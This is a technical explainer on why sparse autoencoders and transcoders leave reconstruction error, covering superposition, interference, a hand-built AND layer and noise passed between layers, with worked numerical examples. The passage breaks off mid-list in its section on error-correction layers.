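# Superposition interference and the reconstruction error of sparse dictionaries

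## Sparse dictionaries, their reconstruction error and two kinds of interference

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, usually by splitting the network into parts simple enough to describe one at a time. Its most popular tool is the sparse dictionary, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active components, which people can then try to label. The rewritten state never matches the original exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of this error first among the method's limitations. They note that OpenAI's GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million components spliced into it, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing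 power.

There are several accounts of what a sparse dictionary's reconstruction error consists of. One is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and that computing on these features produces noise that no small set of components can express. Judging this account requires some terminology and a distinction between two easily confused kinds of interference.

### Activations, features and superposition

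When a neural network processes an input, each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation vector. A language model has one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). In the models relevant here, each vector has up to a few thousand entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French.

It would be convenient if each entry of the vector, each neuron, stood for one feature. Mostly that fails. In a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual remedy is to look for features in directions, that is, in particular mixtures of neurons. If feature $i$ has direction $\phi_i$ and is present with strength $b_i$, the activation is the weighted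 sum

$$x = b_1\phi_1 + b_2\phi_2 + \dots + b_n\phi_n = \Phi b,$$

where the matrix $\Phi$ holds the directions as its columns. With "French" at (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" at (0, 1), a text that is strongly French and mentions a dog in passing might give 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1).

A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than $m$ features in that space by using directions that overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, in overlapping directions.

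Rarity matters because overlap does harm mainly when the overlapping features are active together. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down by the same amount. Each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. A decoder that applies a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, because it fails only on the one input in 10,000 where both are active and cancel. The best linear decoder recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

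Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can read the features back, and that the feature directions overlap, before they call an arrangement superposition. They require overlap because a neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition. If two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the feature directions don't overlap.

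### The two kinds of dictionary

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, its dictionary. Each element of the dictionary is a latent, a word that keeps what the dictionary has learned apart from the features the network really has. An encoder decides how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up the directions:

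$$z = \sigma\big(E(x - c) + e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder's weight matrix, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, $c$ and $e$ are constant offsets, and $z$ lists the activations of the latents. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $c$ and $e$ to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero. Much of this sparsity comes from the function $\sigma$. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Bricken and colleagues used an ordinary ReLU and added an L1 penalty proportional to the total activation of the latents. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and they trained on 8 billion activations.

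The encoder is deliberately simple, with one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity. Older methods of dictionary learning search for the best combination of directions separately for every input. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods but preferred the simple encoder because it scales to billions of examples and because a stronger search might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

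A transcoder has nearly the same form and a different target. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda applied it to the MLP layers of language models, the blocks of neurons that process each token's vector separately. The transcoder receives the layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + e), \qquad \hat{y} = Dz + c, \qquad \hat{y} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

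If the layer turns (1, 2) into (4, 0), a transcoder receives (1, 2) and should output (4, 0), whereas an SAE on the layer's output receives (4, 0) and should reproduce it. A transcoder is attractive because it replaces the computation itself. Its weights connect latents in one layer to latents in another in a way that holds for every input. SAEs placed before and after the layer cannot provide such connections, because the original neurons still sit between them.

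### Measuring what is left over

The reconstruction error of an SAE is the vector $x - \hat{x}$. For a transcoder, the error is the layer's output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the activation is (3, 1) and the SAE returns (2.5, 1.5), the error is (0.5, −0.5), with squared length 0.5.

A squared length means little until one knows how much the activations vary in the first place. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, supplies the scale:

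$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

with both sums over a set of inputs and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. Suppose four inputs leave squared errors of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1, and the squared distances of the four activations from their mean add up to 20. The FVU is then 1/20, or 5%. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that answers with the mean every time scores 1.

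L0 is the average number of latents active per input. If four tokens activate 40, 55, 60 and 45 latents, L0 is 50. An FVU reported without its L0 is nearly uninformative, because the easiest way to lower the error is to allow more active latents.

### Interference in the reading

To find out how strongly feature $i$ is present, the obvious step is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. For directions of length one this gives

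$$\phi_i \cdot x = b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)\, b_j.$$

The sum on the right is read-off interference, the false signal that other active features contribute because their directions overlap with $\phi_i$. It can cause reconstruction error only if the encoder is faulty.

Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: $\phi_1$ = (1, 0), $\phi_2$ = (−0.5, 0.87) and $\phi_3$ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, and by a bound that Shi and colleagues review, no arrangement of three unit vectors in a plane has less total squared overlap. If only the first feature is active, at strength 2, then $x$ = (2, 0). The three read-offs are 2, −1 and −1, and the last two are pure interference. A naive dictionary that used all three as strengths would return $2\phi_1 - \phi_2 - \phi_3$ = (3, 0), an error half the length of the activation. An encoder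 with a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero and returns $2\phi_1$ = (2, 0), which is exact despite the heavy overlap.

Now let the second feature be active too, at strength 1. The activation becomes $2\phi_1 + \phi_2$ = (1.5, 0.87), and the read-offs are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The ReLU encoder gives the first feature the wrong strength, misses the second, and leaves an error of (0, 0.87). The dictionary is still perfect, and an encoder that could search for the fewest directions that add up to $x$ would find strengths 2 and 1 and leave no error.

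The same holds in general. If $x = \Phi b$ exactly, the dictionary contains $\Phi$, and the sparsity rule allows at least as many latents as there are active features, then some allowed setting of the latents rebuilds $x$ perfectly, whatever the overlaps. A dictionary can even rebuild $x$ without identifying the active features. When all three features in the plane are active at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0). A dictionary reproduces this without error by activating no latents, though no decoder could distinguish it from no features being active.

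Read-off interference does cause encoder error, in which the encoder picks the wrong latents or the wrong strengths. A one-step encoder is guaranteed to succeed only when the largest overlap between any two directions is small, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this to argue for encoders that work in several steps. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, assuming features that are either on or off, plus random noise. If a feature's direction overlaps with another without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection of the activation gives the correct probability that the feature is on. The evidence for one feature depends on what else is active, and a single projection cannot take that into account.

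Shi and colleagues compare the layer width needed by a linear map and by a sparse search to read features. When $k$ features are active at once, one fixed linear map needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as $k^2$ to read all of them accurately, while a search for sparse solutions can work with a number proportional to $k$, up to logarithmic factors. A layer can therefore be wide enough for the search but too narrow for the linear map. However, solving the search problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

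### Interference in the activation

Everything so far assumed that $x$ is exactly a sum of feature directions. Computational interference breaks that assumption.

A layer inside the network has to read features from its input before it can do anything with them, and it reads them much as an SAE's encoder does, by a linear projection followed by a nonlinearity. It meets the same false signals. Its neurons also serve several features each, so a neuron that responds to one feature pushes the output in directions that belong to others. Some of this cancels, and the layer's nonlinearity filters some of it out. Whatever survives becomes part of the output, and in a transformer (the architecture of current language models) each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read. The activation is then

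$$x = \Phi b + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the unwanted terms. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger network that has the same features and no interference. In that picture $\eta$ is the noise of the simulation.

With this change, even a dictionary with an ideal encoder and the right directions recovers only $\Phi b$ and leaves $\eta$ as error. A transcoder does no better, because the output it has to match already contains the unwanted terms.

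In the plane, suppose the first feature is active at strength 2 and the layer has added $\eta$ = (0.1, −0.2), so that $x$ = (2.1, −0.2). With one latent allowed, the best reconstruction is $2.1\phi_1$ = (2.1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, −0.2). If two are allowed, the dictionary can match $x$ exactly, at strengths of about 2.22 for the first feature and 0.23 for the third. The extra latent improves the FVU by representing the third feature as active when it is absent.

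Two latents suffice there only because the space has two dimensions. An arbitrary vector in 2,000 dimensions generally takes about 2,000 directions to rebuild exactly, and dictionaries for language models typically have an L0 of about 50. However, $\eta$ may not behave like an arbitrary vector. It has structure, because the same active features produce the same unwanted terms each time, and the form of that structure depends on how the layer computes. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their results.

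### Four sources of error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write an SAE's error as the sum of features it has not learned, a dense remainder, and error that the SAE itself introduces. Computational interference would fall within the dense remainder, which they think could be anything from random noise to nonlinear features. Counting computational interference separately gives four candidate sources of error.

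- Missing features are real features of the network for which the dictionary has no latent. Engels and colleagues assume that a dictionary learns the most common features first, so the missing ones are mostly rare.
- Encoder error comes from the wrong latents or the wrong strengths. A systematic undershoot is a common form of it: in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Engels and colleagues found reconstructions about 10% shorter than the activations. (Their term for introduced error also covers latents whose directions are slightly off, which is a fault of the dictionary.)
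- Dense or curved structure is content that the network does represent, but not as a few straight directions. Some concepts in language models lie on circles, and others may spread over many dimensions at once.
- Computational interference consists of the unwanted terms in $\eta$, which represent nothing about the input that the network has any use for.

These sources of error respond differently to the usual remedy, which is to train a wider dictionary at the same L0. Width directly reduces the error from missing features, though each new latent tends to capture a rarer feature and so removes less error. There is no reason to expect encoder error to shrink, and adding directions to the same space increases the total overlap the encoder has to handle. A better encoder is the natural remedy for that error, but total FVU fell by only 3 to 5% when Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders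 of Gemma Scope SAEs with a search procedure. The error from curved structure falls gradually with width, as more latents tile the curve more finely, while the error from truly dense structure hardly falls at all.

With computational interference, a wider dictionary could in principle learn a latent for each recurring pattern of unwanted terms. This would lower the FVU but fill the dictionary with descriptions of noise. Sharkey and colleagues point out that unlimited widening would end with one latent for every data point, which explains nothing. A falling error curve can therefore mean either that a dictionary is capturing more of what the network represents or that it is memorising by-products of the computation. A curve that levels off may mean that there are no more features to find or only that the encoder has reached its limit. When checking a model for hidden content, it is important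 to know whether the remaining error comes from missing features or pure interference, because only missing features could include the content being sought.

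## How a nonlinear layer produces terms that a sparse dictionary leaves out

The form of the unwanted terms $\eta$ depends on how a layer computes, which nobody knows in detail for a trained language model. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* by designing a layer by hand that provably computes many more functions than it has neurons. Because they specify every weight, we can write down what the neurons output and compare it with what a dictionary would return.

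### Computing every AND with few neurons

Each feature in the task is either present (1) or absent (0). The layer has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron with weight 1 on two features and a bias of −1 computes their AND exactly, since ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and any other combination gives 0. The obvious layer has one such neuron for each pair, which comes to 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

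Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons by letting each one read many features. The weight from each feature to each neuron is 1 with some small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the bias stays at −1. A neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its features is present and 1 if two are. Its output alone doesn't show which two, but the pattern across neurons does, because each pair of features shares its own set of neurons. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons that read both features.

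Suppose three features are present, $p$ = 0.05, and the layer has 8,000 neurons, about 1/62 as many as the obvious layer needs. Each feature connects to about 400 neurons, any two features share about 20, and any three share about one.

- For a pair with both members present, about 19 of the 20 shared neurons output 1, and the one that also reads the third feature outputs 2. The average is 1.05, and the right answer is 1.
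- For a pair with one member present, each of the two other present features sets off about one in 20 of the shared neurons. The average is about 0.1 instead of 0.
- For a pair with neither member present, the average is below 0.01.

All of these errors are positive, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. They are also only typical values, and some of the 2,991 pairs with exactly one member present will have errors several times as large as 0.1.

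To say when a layer has computed something despite such errors, Hänni and colleagues define ε-linear representation. If $a(x)$ is the activation on input $x$ and $f_k(x)$ is the true value of feature $k$, the features are ε-linearly represented when each has a read-off vector $r_k$ such that

$$|r_k \cdot a(x) - f_k(x)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every feature and every input.}$$

The usual definition of linear representation is weaker than ε-linear representation. It requires only that some flat boundary separates the activations where a feature is present from those where it is absent, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily narrow. Hänni and colleagues show that with such narrow gaps, there may be no MLP layer whose output linearly separates the AND of two features. If the two features are ε-linearly represented, a layer with two neurons can do this.

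The definition constrains only the activation's dot products with the read-off vectors. Hänni and colleagues note in an appendix that the features remain ε-linearly represented after adding a large vector almost orthogonal to all of them. A layer can therefore meet the definition even when much of its activation is unrelated to the features, but a sparse dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation.

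#### How many neurons the guarantee needs

The guarantee assumes a fixed limit on the number of features present at once. If each of $F$ features has its own input entry, the proof shows that a number of neurons proportional to $\log^8 F/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to keep every error below $\varepsilon$. This number grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is very large even when $F$ is small. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1 (the theorem leaves the constant open), 1,000 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ require about 500 million neurons, a thousand times more than a layer with one neuron per pair. The construction needs fewer neurons than that layer only above roughly 400,000 features. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the layer with 8,000 neurons, which only illustrates the mechanism.

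When the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer first has to read them by dot products, and the required width rises to about $\sqrt{F}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. (The abstract of the paper gives the larger figure of $F^{2/3}$, which matches the theorem for deep circuits.)

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logical operations, computing $M$ features takes at least on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ neurons, so $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Storing $M$ features without computing them can take as few as $\log M$ neurons. The lower bound on computation does not rule out computing all pairs in a layer whose width grows only as a power of $\log F$. As Shi and colleagues explain, the bound applies to networks that can carry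 out every task in a family. The all-pairs layer carries out one fixed task and leaves the choice of pairs to the read-off vectors, which the bound does not count.

Little or no training is needed for such an arrangement. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias already ε-linearly represents the AND of every pair of features. The read-off vector for a pair has a positive entry for each neuron where the two features' weights have the same sign, and a negative entry where the signs differ. These contributions cancel on average unless both features are present. There is also some evidence from training, where the small network in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) learned a similar sparse code over its neurons, though for continuous values and not for ANDs.

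### What a dictionary of ANDs misses

Hänni and colleagues bound the errors in the read-offs but don't calculate what a sparse dictionary would leave out. Their construction is simple enough to work this out by counting. None of the figures below come from their paper.

Let $q$ be the number of present features that a neuron reads. Its output is ReLU($q$ − 1), and for every $q$ this equals an alternating sum:

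$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q-1) = \binom{q}{2} - \binom{q}{3} + \binom{q}{4} - \dots$$

The terms count the pairs, triples, quadruples and so on among the $q$ features. For $q \geq 1$, the binomial theorem gives $1 - q + \binom{q}{2} - \binom{q}{3} + \dots = 0$, and the identity follows. For $q = 0$, both sides are 0. A neuron with three present features outputs $3 - 1 = 2$, and one with four outputs $6 - 4 + 1 = 3$.

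Doing this for all neurons at once splits up the activation vector. Let $v_{k\ell}$ be the vector with a 1 for each neuron that reads both $k$ and $\ell$, and a 0 elsewhere, and define $v_{k\ell j}$ in the same way for triples. Then

$$a = \sum_{\text{pairs present}} v_{k\ell} \;-\; \sum_{\text{triples present}} v_{k\ell j} \;+\; \dots$$

A dictionary with one element per AND, each with strength 1 when its AND is true, returns the first sum, and the remaining terms make up $\eta$.

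In the layer with 8,000 neurons and three features present, about 57 neurons read exactly two of the three and output 1. About one neuron reads all three and outputs 2. The squared length of the activation is therefore about 57 + 4 = 61. The dictionary reconstructs the 57 neurons correctly but predicts 3 for the neuron that reads all three features, because that neuron belongs to all three pairs. The squared error is 1, or about 1.6% of the squared length.

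The error grows quickly with the number of features present. A neuron that receives input from $q$ of them has an error of $\binom{q-1}{2}$, which is 1 for three features, 3 for four and 6 for five. When 20 features are present, about 2,100 neurons are active and the squared length of the activation vector is about 4,730. The error accounts for about 2,390 of that, or about half.

#### Letting the strengths vary

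That half depends on fixing the strengths at 1, but a real SAE's encoder can produce other strengths. With three features present, the best common strength is about 0.95, which only lowers the leftover from 1.6% to 1.4%. With 20 present, a common strength of 0.6 lowers it from half to about 9%. However, the strength of a latent for "French and mentions a dog" would then fall from 0.95 to 0.6 because more unrelated features are present. The AND is 1 in both cases, so the strength would no longer match the feature.

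The layer also barely works when 20 features are present. Its average reading is then 1.9 instead of 1 for a pair with both members present, and 0.95 instead of 0 for a pair with only one. If $s$ features are present and $ps$ is small, the false reading for a pair with one member present is about $p(s-1)$, and the leftover is about $p(s-2)/3$ of the squared length. A layer that keeps these false readings to 0.1 therefore has a leftover of at most about 3%. With 20 features present and 20 neurons per pair, such a layer would need about 720,000 neurons, which is more than the number of pairs.

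If the layer computes accurately and the dictionary contains every AND, the higher-order terms are a weak explanation for large reconstruction errors. Both conditions are questionable for real networks, and superposition in the input makes accurate computation harder.

#### Superposed inputs add more

Suppose that the 1,000 features are represented as random directions in 500 dimensions instead of each having its own input entry. Each neuron reads about 50 features, and each reading picks up interference from the three features that are present. The summed interference on a neuron's input has a standard deviation of about 0.55.

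Interference most affects the neurons that read exactly one of the present features. Without interference, their input is 1 − 1 = 0, right at the threshold, so any positive interference switches them on. About half of the roughly 1,080 such neurons fire. Together they add about 160 to the squared length of the activation, which is 61 without interference.

Read-off interference at the input thus becomes computational interference at the output. Some of this interference depends on one present feature at a time, so a latent for that feature could carry it, but the rest depends on which features are present together. A lower bias would silence many of these neurons but would also lower the output for true ANDs, so the read-offs would have to scale the signal back up. Trained networks presumably make some such compromise, so the figure of 160 illustrates the effect and is not an estimate for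 any real model.

### Dictionaries that do represent the leftover

Several dictionaries can represent the layer's output, even with three features present, but each is too large or has too many active elements to be of much use. The table compares three dictionaries for 1,000 features and 8,000 neurons, with strengths fixed at 1 for pairs and −1 for triples.

| Dictionary | Elements | Active with 3 features present | Left over | Active with 20 features present | Left over |
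|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per pair | 499,500 | 3 | 1.6% | 190 | 50% |
| Pairs and triples | 166,666,500 | 4 | 0% | 1,330 | 16% |
| The neurons themselves | 8,000 | 58 | 0% | about 2,100 | 0% |

Adding an element for each triple of features removes the error completely when three features are present, but requires another 166,167,000 elements. With 20 features present, the error falls only to 16%, because groups of four or more features also contribute. For inputs with exactly three features, a dictionary could instead have one element for each of the 166,167,000 possible sets of three. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active element, but only because it stores every case separately.

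The neurons, by contrast, form a small dictionary that is exact for every input. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of notes by an interpretability researcher, points out that a network's own standard basis already gives perfect reconstruction, so an SAE's dictionary probably has to be much sparser than the original activations to provide any insight. In the example, the neuron dictionary uses 58 active elements where the pair dictionary uses three, and no single neuron identifies an AND.

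A dictionary will therefore leave an error if it has roughly one element per AND and roughly as many active elements as there are true ANDs. Reducing this error to zero takes either a vastly larger dictionary or many more active elements.

Even this claim assumes that the dictionary learns ANDs, and an SAE trained at a low L0 might not. With 20 features present, most active neurons output $q$ − 1, which is linear in the single features apart from a constant. A dictionary with one element for each of the 1,000 input features, plus a constant offset, can then reconstruct the activation with only 20 active elements, leaving about 16% of the squared length. Using the 190 active pairs at their best common strength leaves 9%, but takes more than nine times as many active elements. The single-feature SAE would therefore look successful, but its error would contain the ANDs that the layer computes,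 so one can't treat that error as noise in this setting.

When only three features are present, the same small dictionary leaves about 80%, so the elements an SAE learns depend on how sparse the features are.

Hänni and colleagues expect that a network can store and compute with at most about as many features as the square of the activation dimension, and they recommend scaling dictionary size with that square. For 8,000 neurons, that is 64 million elements. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained already had half as many elements as the square of their layer's width. Hänni and colleagues also recommend encoders that discard small positive values as well as negative ones, since a plain ReLU lets through positive interference of the kind seen in the AND layer. JumpReLU and TopK encoders discard both. Neither recommendation removes the higher-order terms, though a threshold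 should stop many false readings from becoming active latents.

### Directions that the network never uses

The figure of 1.6% favours the dictionary because it counts every AND as a feature, and there is no reason for a network to use all 499,500 of them. Suppose that later layers use a random 1%. When three features are present, three ANDs are true, and on about 97% of inputs the network uses none of them. The neurons still produce the same activation with a squared length of 61, all of which is now a by-product. A dictionary of only the ANDs in use would miss nearly all of the activation, while a dictionary of all the ANDs would have a low error but almost 500,000 latents with no role in the network's behaviour.

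Hänni and colleagues warn that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or an SAE can find a concept that the network never uses, because random weights are enough to represent ANDs. They suggest this may explain an earlier finding that probes on language models could detect the exclusive-or of arbitrary concepts.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises a wider form of this worry. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. It argues that methods that study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations. One reason it gives is that networks approximate functions, and the approximation leaves extra directions in the activations.

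#### The x² example

In the post's simplest case, an MLP with ten hidden neurons takes a number $x$ and learns to output $x^2$. Each neuron contributes one bent line, and the output layer combines the ten lines into an approximate parabola. The hidden activation has ten dimensions, but the output depends on only one direction, the one given by the output weights. An SAE trained on the hidden activations doesn't use those weights, so it has to reconstruct all ten dimensions.

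An even smaller version, not in the post, has three neurons, ReLU($x$), ReLU($x$ − 1) and ReLU($x$ − 2), with output weights 1, 2 and 2. At $x$ = 1, 2 and 3 the activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the outputs are 1, 4 and 9, the squares of $x$. The part of the activation that lies along the output weights makes up 9/14 of its squared length at $x$ = 3, but only 1/9 at $x$ = 1.

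Suppose an SAE has the three directions (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The activation at $x$ = 3 is the sum of all three, and the activation at $x$ = 2 is the sum of the first two. The SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly, using a linear encoder followed by a ReLU to find the strength of each direction, so the FVU is 0. The latents represent something like "how far $x$ is above 0, up to 1", "how far $x$ is above 1, up to 2" and "how far $x$ is above 2", and none of them represents $x^2$. People could easily label these latents, but the labels would describe the pieces from which the network builds its approximation.

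With one output, it is easy to find the direction that matters by inspecting the output weights. Apollo Research therefore adds a second example, in which an MLP layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions. Each function takes one sparse number as input, needs ten neurons and writes its result to a space of 10,000 dimensions. The example builds on Apollo Research's earlier work on circuits in superposition, according to which the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total parameter count, not their number of neurons.

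Here the functions need 800,000 neuron slots in total, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional subspace of the activations, and these subspaces have to overlap. Perhaps only one direction in each subspace matters to later layers. Apollo Research expects an SAE to split the subspaces into many directions that almost certainly don't line up with the ones that matter. The latents would still cluster in the right subspaces and so be related to their functions, which means the examples that activate them most strongly could look meaningful. But the connections between these latents and the next layer would be unexpectedly complicated.

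#### Objections and replies

One commenter on the post doubted that this is much of a problem. They argued that if an SAE uses five or ten latents to rebuild a representation of $x^2$, those latents still activate on inputs where the network needs $x^2$, much as other latents do on related inputs, and that the $x^2$ feature can be found from the network's later computation, for instance with a transcoder. The commenter accepted that a dictionary could fill up with such latents, but tentatively thought the empirical results were evidence against this.

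Apollo Research replied that most of these points apply equally to the neurons. Neurons also represent the activations faithfully (more faithfully than an SAE), and studying the later computation can also show what matters in them. But working that out is the whole purpose of a decomposition. Apollo Research expected a basic transcoder to struggle, since it would have to combine many latents to form $x^2$, but thought it would probably work.

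The commenter answered that knowing which concepts a network represents, but not their exact structure, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all. This seems right to me about what SAEs are useful for, however faithful they are, but it does not affect the point about reconstruction error.

Another commenter suggested testing whether a network uses a latent by changing its strength and watching the output. Apollo Research agreed that this gives some signal, but asked how it would distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that is merely close to one. Someone who had repeated the $x^2$ experiment suggested a more direct solution, analysing gradients instead of activations. This recovers the right direction in that network because the gradient with respect to the activations is always a multiple of the output weights. Gradients carry information about later layers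 that the activations lack. One participant had tried to make related quantities sparse in a project on splitting up weights, not in SAE training, and found the optimisation brittle.

Apollo Research conceded that the post contains no conclusive argument, which is why its title includes "may be". The examples show that a dictionary can fail in this way, but nobody has measured how many latents in a real SAE are pieces of an approximation.

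Bushnaq describes a related failure that can occur without interference. In the example, a network represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction and others read "size". The activation can be written exactly as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but using both at full strength gives twice the activation. Halving all the strengths corrects the sum, but the latents then no longer equal the quantities that the circuits read. So a dictionary can have no reconstruction error even when no dictionary has latents that match all of the network's features. One objection was that the attributes are the real units and the animals are just common combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that circuits which look up facts about elephants would be very hard to recognise in a graph made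 of attributes.

Reconstruction error depends on where the dictionary is placed. An SAE on the hidden neurons is trained to reconstruct the unused directions too, so it either uses latents on them or leaves them as error. A transcoder has to match only the layer's output, so in the three-neuron example the unused directions disappear, although the transcoder still needs three ReLU latents to reproduce the bent line. In the layer with 80,000 functions, the unused directions don't disappear completely. Each neuron also has output weights for about 19 other functions, and 80,000 output directions can't all be orthogonal in 10,000 dimensions, so some computational interference reaches later layers.

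## Noise passed between layers and the terms that cancel it

In a deep network, a layer also writes its results into a space that later layers read, so its small errors in reading absent features become part of the activation.

Suppose a layer computes $F$ output features and writes feature $k$ along the direction $\phi_k$. It has no access to the true value $f_k$, only to a reading $f_k + \varepsilon_k$ that it takes from its neurons. The layer multiplies each direction by the reading, so it writes

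$$y = \sum_{k\ \text{active}} f_k\,\phi_k \;+\; \sum_{\text{all } k} \varepsilon_k\,\phi_k .$$

The first sum has one term for each active feature. The second has one for every feature the layer can compute, because the output weights multiply a reading of 0.01 for an absent feature just as they multiply a reading of 1 for a present one.

### How much noise small errors add up to

Suppose 20 of 100,000 output features are active at strength 1, and the typical reading error is 0.01 per feature. If the feature directions are nearly orthogonal, the signal has a squared length of about 20 and the noise has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.01² = 10. The noise then makes up a third of the total, even though each error is only 1% of an active feature's strength. With a typical error of 0.003, the noise falls to 0.9, or about 4% of the total.

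The figure of 10 assumes that the errors don't reinforce one another. Written out, the squared length of the noise is

$$\sum_k \varepsilon_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \varepsilon_j \varepsilon_k\, (\phi_j \cdot \phi_k),$$

and the second sum has to average out. It does so if the errors have unrelated signs, or if the output directions are unrelated to the errors. It doesn't if a layer writes its readings back along the directions it read them from, because the features with positive errors are then the ones whose directions lean towards the activation. In that case the noise is larger, but it mostly points along the activation itself and so amounts to a change of scale.

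*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the assumption. Li and colleagues store $k$ active features in $n$ dimensions using random directions, and prove that once the stored vector is fixed, the readings of all inactive features are exactly independent, with a typical size of $\sqrt{k/n}$. The support is weaker for functions of several features. If a layer computes the AND of every pair, one unusually high reading can cause errors in every AND that involves that feature, so errors come in bursts. Li and colleagues study a single layer and don't consider what happens when the next layer takes its output as input.

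By their formula, a plain linear reading with 20 active features needs 200,000 dimensions to reach a typical error of 0.01, which is more dimensions than there are features. In 2,000 dimensions, the typical error is 0.1 and the noise has a squared length of 1,000. The worked example therefore assumes that the layer's neurons have already filtered out most of the interference.

The AND layer with 8,000 neurons does little such filtering. Suppose it writes all 499,500 ANDs along random directions when three features are present. Counting as before, the three true ANDs contribute a squared length of about 3, and the false readings contribute more than 200. Most of the false contribution comes from pairs with neither feature present, even though their average reading is below 0.01. A layer can therefore meet the definition of ε-linear representation and still write mostly noise.

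A dictionary with 20 active latents can capture almost none of this noise. In the example with 100,000 features, suppose the activation has 2,000 dimensions and the dictionary has the right direction for every feature. The 20 latents represent the 20 active features, and adjusting their strengths can capture about 1% of the noise. Each extra latent captures at most about another 1%, because the noise is spread over all 2,000 dimensions and even the best-aligned of the 100,000 directions points only slightly towards it. Doubling L0 to 40 would capture less than a fifth of the noise.

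### Why noise grows with depth

The next layer reads its features from an activation that contains both the signal and the noise. In 2,000 dimensions, the 20 active features cause a typical reading error of $\sqrt{20/2000}$ = 0.1, and the noise raises this slightly, to $\sqrt{30/2000}$ = 0.12. But if the layer wrote all 100,000 readings to new directions without filtering them, the new noise would have a squared length of about 1,500, compared with 20 for the signal.

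Reading $F$ features from $n$ dimensions and writing them out again generally multiplies the squared length of any noise by about $F/n$, which is greater than 1 whenever the features are in superposition. Here $F/n$ is 50, so a second unfiltered layer would multiply the squared length by 50 again. Hänni and colleagues warn that simply stacking AND layers in their own construction risks errors that grow exponentially with depth.

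### Error-correction layers

Their solution is to put an error-correction layer after each layer that computes. It relies on every feature being either 0 or 1, so that a reading of 0.08 almost certainly means 0 and a reading of 0.93 almost certainly means 1. Rounding each reading separately would take at least one neuron per feature, and there are more features than neurons. The layer therefore rounds mixtures of readings:

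1. It assigns each feature a random set of about $\sqrt{n/k}$ of its $n$ neurons, with a random plus or minus sign for each.
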